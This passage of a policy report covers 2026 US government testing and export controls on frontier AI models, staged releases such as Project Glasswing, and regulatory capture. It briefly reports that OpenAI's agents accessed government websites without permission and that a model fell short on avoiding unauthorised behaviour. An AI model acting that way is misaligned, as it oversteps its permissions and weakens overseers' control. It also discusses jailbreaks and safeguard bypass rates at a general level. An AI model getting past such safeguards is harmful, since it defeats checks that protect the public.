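Lutnick attached conditions. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers for an Anthropic customer that had sued over the order, sums up these terms in its title.

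Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft had four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
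- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale might have helped in June, because Anthropic and the government could have argued about a score instead of whether any jailbreak was acceptable, though it would not have settled who had the final say.

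### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to ask to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices requested these restrictions while Fable 5 was still offline. Altman told his staff on 24 June that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reports.

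The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. It covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already public. If Terra's hacking ability was also comparable, the security case for restricting it was much weaker than for Sol.

OpenAI said publicly, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which sounds more like giving notice than asking permission. But Altman had told his staff that the government would approve customers, and the emails in the government's index of withheld records support his account.

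OpenAI argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model fell below its internal "critical" threshold for hacking. It conceded that such tests can't cover every way of using a model and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

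OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It did not object to releasing a model in stages, and it went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to get a broad release within weeks.

CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

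OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). That was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the threat fairly explicit. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). Taking part is much less voluntary if declining may lead to export controls.

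### Can export law control access to a model?

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

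Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the second, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

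It is even less clear that using a model exports anything. A customer sends a request to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but not the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

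The government could argue that a model's answers are controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. Rozenshtein thinks this is plausible for dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

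Another argument for treating the use of a model as an export is that it could gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a competitor sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Skilled people can often reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover releasing that version to foreign nationals in the United States. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make that release an export, it's hard to see why distillation should make using a model one.

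Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Lawyers who wrote later and could read the letter were more sceptical. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with free speech protections, since courts have treated published computer code as speech.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has ruled on the order's legality, so Commerce can try the same approach again. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to every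 developer.

### What remains undisclosed

The government has not published the analysis behind the order. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI handles such assessments within the department. But Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised both the original safeguards and the new ones. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on the letter, although they would for an export licence.

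Several other gaps make the two cases hard to judge:

- The public knows Amazon's report mainly through the conflicting descriptions of Anthropic and unnamed officials.
- Anthropic has not said which official approved the launch of Fable 5, or on what terms.
- Officials have not explained how they chose the organisations that could use Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 early.
- Neither OpenAI nor the government has said what CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6 found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

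Because of these gaps, nobody outside the government and the companies can say whether the restrictions prevented harm. That would require knowing what attackers could have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days that they couldn't have done with another model. Anthropic's comparison suggests they could have done very little more, at least with Amazon's technique, but officials may have had evidence of something worse. The absence of a known attack would prove little either way, since there might have been no attack even if the model had stayed online.

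Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market policy experts, warned that unexplained controls would lead companies to "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the policy changes were bad for investors and did not improve security.

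The Anthropic case also shows that cooperating early gives a developer little protection. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and given them access to Fable 5 before launch, but the government still forced it to withdraw the model three days after release. The testing may still have been useful, since no test can rule out a jailbreak that someone finds later. But the company and the government had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, or on who should decide.

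### Later restrictions and delays

No further export controls on an American company's AI model had come to light by early December 2026, but in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to certain American organisations, though it is not clear whether the government required this.

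OpenAI also delayed a model that month, but on its own initiative. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on avoiding unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its AI agents had accessed government websites without permission.

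## Does releasing to selected partners first reduce harm?

Giving selected partners a model first has probably reduced harm where the partners maintain their own software and can update it quickly. It has done much less for open-source software, whose maintainers can't keep up with the flaws that AI models find. The main evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic began giving chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A downloadable model with similar hacking ability came out less than five months later.

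### Where the idea comes from

Security researchers already have a convention for handling dangerous knowledge. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer writes a patch (a correction to the code), and the finder publishes the details after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks, gives the usual period as 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the flaw. Anthropic follows these periods for the flaws Claude finds, though VulnCheck, a security firm, notes that the company's policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions.

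The same reasoning applies to releasing a model that can find software flaws to defenders first. They use it to search their own software and fix what they find before attackers have anything as good.

AI developers had staged releases before, for other reasons. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November. The delay gave researchers time to study the risk, but there was no patch to protect readers from misleading text.

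The security convention fits hacking better, because software can be patched. But a patch removes only one flaw, while a model's ability to find flaws is general, and other developers will reproduce it. Anthropic can decide when to release its own model but can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. Deciding who should get a model early is also much harder than deciding whom to tell about a flaw. Flawed software usually has an obvious maintainer, whereas almost any organisation with a computer network could use a model that finds flaws.

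AI is also weakening the original convention. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so maintainers need to release patches faster. In open-source software, the patch is a clue because anyone can read the changed code.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and what they found

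Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners: the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic had about 50 partners by late May and later added many more.

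*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and combine these into complete attacks. As Epoch AI explains, an attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them. A defender can do a lot just by finding flaws, although a working exploit helps to prove that a flaw is serious.

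After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. These are the partners' own reports, and Anthropic withheld most of the details while the flaws were still open to attack.

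Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and judged that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical.

### How many flaws got fixed?

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

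Five months later the backlog was much larger. The figures that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November cover flaws of all severities, including some found by other Claude models:

| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
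| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received. Even if every patch came after Glasswing's launch, they averaged only about 21 a week, and at that rate the remaining reports would take around four years. This estimate is crude because some reports are wrong and better tools may speed up patching. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

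The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity. He counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, compared with 629 on its dashboard. The ledger may be behind because it reveals a flaw's details only when the disclosure period ends. It also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of the company's own findings. Garrity therefore seems to have misread them as evidence that other people had found the flaws first.

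Garrity tracked 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. He takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. Attackers would also have exploited few of them if private disclosure had worked, so the number is weak evidence for either explanation.

In June, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. He called this "trust us" approach a big problem. Anthropic partly addresses it with a ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the full report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

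### How long did the head start last?

Other models caught up at different times, depending on the ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, that same April, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses of flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. If that is right, partners had little or no head start in some kinds of bug-finding.

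The lead in building exploits lasted longer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then the best open model, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Leading American models gained full control of the target on 20 of them, while Kimi K3 did so on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Most of that lead soon disappeared. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Axios also reported that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. A researcher quoted by Baptista and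 Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason to delay open weights.

Anthropic's researchers accepted that the head start was over, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. NIST estimated that the model was still about four months behind the leading American systems, so attackers who relied on it did not have the best tools.

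The period from 7 April to late August is about 20 weeks, near the low end of the four to seven months by which UK AISI estimated that open models usually trail closed ones. UK AISI had cautioned that this estimate might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

In principle, 20 weeks is long enough to protect a user. A Red Hat executive said in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. With the two weeks a maintainer needed to write a patch, the total is about eight weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, while findings waited for someone to check them or maintainers worked through other reports.

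### A worked example

Suppose partners use a new model to find 1,000 serious flaws, and maintainers fix 60 a week. If attackers get a similar model after 10 weeks, 400 flaws remain:

1,000 − (10 × 60) = 400

If attackers catch up after 3 weeks, 820 remain. Without any head start, attackers could search for all 1,000.

How quickly maintainers fix flaws matters as much as how long the head start is. If there are 1,000 flaws and maintainers fix 20 a week, a 10-week head start would leave 800 unfixed. At 60 a week, a 3-week head start would leave 820. Finding more flaws doesn't help if maintainers are already fixing them as fast as they can.

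Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. If that takes six weeks, only the patches from the first four weeks protect anyone by week 10, and attackers can still use 760 of the 1,000 flaws. If partners get only a 3-week head start, no patch is installed in time, and attackers can use all 1,000.

Fixing most of the flaws may still leave most organisations exposed. Suppose the partners find 1,000 flaws, and a company's software contains five of them, picked at random. Once maintainers have fixed 600, the chance that all five have been fixed is about 8% (0.6⁵). This overstates the danger if maintainers fix the worst flaws first, if an attacker needs several flaws at once, or if attackers don't find the same flaws as the partners.

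### Restricting the ability instead of the model

OpenAI's programmes for giving defenders special access include Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. In September 2026, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which it said had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking, but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Under Glasswing in April, by contrast, the public got no version of Mythos.

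OpenAI's approach restricts ordinary users much less, since they can still use the model for writing, research and most programming. But it relies on safeguards to stop the public from using the restricted abilities, and outsiders have repeatedly got past such safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, it launched Fable 5, its filtered version of Mythos 5.

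By then the two companies' methods were quite similar. Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program that let security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. Such a program can admit far more defenders than a list of partners, including people at small firms. But the developer has to check who they are, and a criminal with a convincing job title might pass the check.

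### Telling the government first: the cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

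The companies again followed the approach of private disclosure, but this repair is much slower because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and organisations have to move to different algorithms. A 90-day deadline would be far too short for the whole internet to do that. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, which they say does not share the weaknesses. They plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

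Withholding the methods could prevent serious harm, because an attacker who knew which algorithm was weak, and roughly how, could concentrate on it while most websites still relied on it. But other governments and criminals can learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a New York Times report in Khaleej Times.

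The public has to trust the companies and officials on how practical an attack would be and how urgently to act. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* notes that the NSA had warned days earlier of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements can be true if an attack is difficult today but likely to get easier. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports some outside confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which judged the discovery new and valid after a US briefing.

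Anthropic was much more open in July, when it published two cryptographic attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attacks affected no system in current use. Publication also let others check the results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the finder of a complete attack can share the code so that others can confirm it recovers secret keys. Subtler results may need a machine-checked proof, and experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right claim.

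OpenAI and Anthropic could have published hashes of their methods, as Anthropic does for software flaws. Outsiders would have learned nothing about the attack from the hashes, but could later have used them to check what the companies knew in December.

Telling a government first is riskier when the agency involved also spies. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for an unfixed weakness. The statement mentions no limit on how the government may use the findings. Secrecy also depends on the companies' security. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, cites a Financial Times finding that both companies could withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state.

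### Who pays for the delay?

Organisations outside the partner list have to defend themselves with weaker tools, and attackers may target them for that reason. They benefit when a partner fixes software that everyone uses, such as a browser or an operating system, but they get much less help with their own code or with open-source programs that nobody maintains. Independent researchers also can't check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. The security experts who protested against the June restrictions on Anthropic argued that taking good tools from defenders is itself dangerous.

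The chosen companies get a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early use of Mythos could help them improve those products before smaller rivals can. Anthropic benefits too, because it launched Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code with its public models, while Glasswing was drawing attention to the danger. The tool is useful to defenders, but it also gives Anthropic a financial interest in people believing they need such tools. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would make favouritism easier to detect. So far the same concerns apply to the partners that the government approved for GPT-5.6.

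Restricted access also concentrates risk. In April the journalist Kelsey Piper said that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, which quoted her, added that this greatly increased the incentive to steal the model. Adding partners means more people could leak a finding or misuse their access, but organisations that are left out have one less way to protect themselves.

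Another drawback is that partners may not share what they learn. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic first bound partners to confidentiality, then decided in May to let them share their findings publicly. Keeping an unpatched flaw private makes sense, but general lessons about how to work with the model could have helped other defenders from the start.

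The original idea did not anticipate the extra work for maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said its private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. More partners would probably make this worse unless someone combined their reports. Gold Eagle, a US government programme launched in July, is meant to do this kind of work.

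### When a head start helps

A head start is most useful to organisations that can fix their own software. Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can send updates straight to users. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Defenders' ability to fix flaws quickly can matter more than having the strongest model. Within three weeks of Claude Security's launch, users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. The comparison with the 75 patches for serious open-source flaws is rough, because the 2,100 cover all severities, but it suggests that giving many defenders a good public model can achieve more than giving a few the best one. A developer that wants to protect open-source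 software would do well to supply tested patches and pay for maintainers' time, as well as report flaws.

Early access also gives partners a head start only until a competitor publicly releases a model that can do the same work. After that, restricting access mostly holds back defenders. After late August, withholding Mythos could no longer keep attackers from building sophisticated exploits, though it still denied them a somewhat better tool. Developers can't know in advance when a competitor will catch up, so they should help partners fix the most dangerous flaws in the first few weeks.

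Finally, a restriction needs an end point. Private disclosure has a deadline partly because maintainers might otherwise never fix the flaw. Anthropic gave no end date for Glasswing, saying only that it would release such models generally once it had much stronger safeguards. It could also have promised to review the restriction whenever outside tests found a freely available model of similar ability.

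## Does cooperation lead to regulatory capture or political pressure?

Cooperation between developers and government testers has created some of the conditions for regulatory capture, but there is no public case of a tester softening a finding to please a company. There is stronger evidence of political pressure. In 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also removed CAISI's director within days of his appointment, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, and told the centre to stop publishing its reports.

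### How an industry can acquire its regulator

The classic theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*), but economists and lawyers have linked it with his article ever since.

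Stigler treated government power as something an industry can acquire. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, so established firms often prefer rules that keep newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, for example, American regulators had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. The industry doesn't need to bribe politicians, because it can offer them votes and resources in exchange, such as campaign contributions or help with fund-raising.

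Voters rarely stop this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 300 million people $2 each. The public loses $600 million, which is more than the $500 million the companies gain. But few voters would spend an afternoon fighting over $2, while each company could spend millions on lobbying and still profit.

Stigler's best evidence came from weight limits on trucks, which competed with railways on short journeys. In the early 1930s, American states set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. His results on occupational licensing were much weaker, and more than half were not statistically significant. According to a critique in ProMarket, he overclaimed when he wrote that industries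 acquire regulation "as a rule". Moss and Carpenter, who edited a book on preventing capture, likewise conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the more extreme diagnoses and that capture comes in degrees.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later economic models of how companies influence regulators. These models have three levels: a political authority such as Congress, a regulator and a company. Congress can't see what the company knows, so it relies on the regulator to find out and report back. The company may gain if the regulator keeps quiet. It can encourage this by offering the prospect of a well-paid job, choosing which information to share, or making threats.

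These models of regulatory capture fit pre-release testing quite well. The developer knows the most about an AI model, the tester learns some of it, and Congress and the public depend on the tester to tell them what it learned. A captured tester would probably say little in public, but so would an honest one with good security reasons for secrecy.

AI regulation may be especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, often from large companies with a stake in the answer.

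### What policy experts said about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how the AI industry influences American policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and think tank staff, mostly in the United States. None was then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

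| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler had expected established firms to seek rules that burden their rivals. Only three interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition. In one, an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a company already needs a billion dollars to train a model.

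The study helps show where capture might happen, but it is weaker evidence of whether capture has happened. The sample was small, some interviewees came through referrals, and the experts were giving opinions about a mostly private process. The interviews also took place before the US institute signed its first testing agreements. But the worry about agenda-setting applies directly to testing, because a company that helps choose the tests can influence which dangers officials look for.

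### Are there signs of capture in testing?

Friendly relations alone don't amount to capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition, which Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* quotes, requires that the industry's own intent or action repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest. A critic therefore needs to show both a bad decision and a company's part in it. For pre-release testing, such evidence might look like this:

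| Source of influence | Evidence that would point to capture |
|---|---|
| Access to models | A tester drops a critical finding after a developer threatens to withhold its next model |
| Careers | Testers are consistently easier on companies that used to employ them or later hire them |
| Voluntary tests | Developers cite the tests to defeat a law that would have protected the public better |
| Privately shared rules | Small developers lose business because only large ones knew the terms |

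Testers' dependence on developers for access is well documented. Private evaluators also depend on developers. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) notes that the largest companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them.

Any effect of this dependence on the findings is still conjecture. UK AISI has published embarrassing results about both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is evidence against capture in Britain. Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but this doesn't look like retaliation because the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to wait. CAISI is harder to judge because it publishes so little. If it resumed publishing, outsiders could compare its findings with UK AISI's on the same models and see whether either institute was consistently more lenient.

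CAISI also depends on developers for political support. In early 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, its staff expected cuts from DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) lists tech industry support among the reasons the office survived, along with pushback from Congress and the technical skills of the institute's staff. Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the institute, so Musk had influence over the budget of a body that was due to test his models.

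OpenAI defended CAISI again in June 2026, after the White House restricted the centre's work. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may want better testing, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer technical staff it knows over security officials who might delay a launch. Whatever OpenAI's motives, CAISI would find it awkward to criticise one of its main defenders, even if OpenAI never asked for a favour.

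Staff have also moved between developers and institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Collin Burns went from Anthropic to CAISI in 2026. No published evidence links either move to a lenient test, but a tester who hopes for a job at a developer might test its models less strictly, even without an offer. A strict ban on such moves could leave a government with less capable staff, because few people outside the leading companies have the skills to test their models.

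It is harder to tell whether companies offer voluntary tests to avoid a law. Some experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried that companies set the agenda for regulation by announcing their own safety policies first. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry partly regulates itself. Companies clearly have some influence over what kind of oversight governments consider. But President Trump had promised to cut AI regulation before most of the current agreements existed, so the United States might have relied on voluntary tests even without lobbying.

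The White House's decision to explain its unpublished framework mainly to large companies looks most like the kind of rule Stigler had in mind. Fixed costs also favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's example of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which made banking safer but whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit. A $5 million review would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05% of its revenue, but would cost one with $20 million in sales 25%.

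Few small developers have to pay for a review so far, because the framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models. But Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold for frontier models will eventually cover smaller firms as the technology advances. For now, large developers' more plausible advantage is that they know the terms in advance and can plan their launches around them. Nobody has publicly documented a small developer that lost business as a result.

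### Does close contact have to be harmful?

Officials can't learn how frontier models work without spending time with the people who build them. Reiss (2014), writing about regulation in general, argues that presuming that close ties between regulators and industry are bad hinders clear thinking and good policy. Wei and colleagues also accept that some industry participation is desirable, particularly when it gives officials technical knowledge.

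Anthropic's filter for questions about nuclear weapons and the repairs to ChatGPT Agent support this, since neither would have worked well if the two sides had communicated only through formal letters. Araujo and colleagues sensibly describe the institutes' closeness to industry as productive but a possible threat to their impartiality.

Defenders can also argue that companies have less to gain from capturing a testing institute than a regulator. An institute can't issue licences, set prices or keep competitors out of the market, which are the benefits Stigler thought companies wanted. This was a good argument in 2024, when the American institute had about a dozen staff and only gave advice. It is weaker now because an institute without legal powers depends more on companies' goodwill than a regulator does, and its assessments can influence officials who do have power, as they may have done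 with the June export controls.

A company looking for favours today would probably approach the officials who choose trusted partners or impose export controls instead. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Amazon had little obvious reason to damage Anthropic, since it is an investor in the company. But a competitor with the same access could delay a rival's launch, and the public would have no record of the conversation.

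### How the government has put pressure on companies

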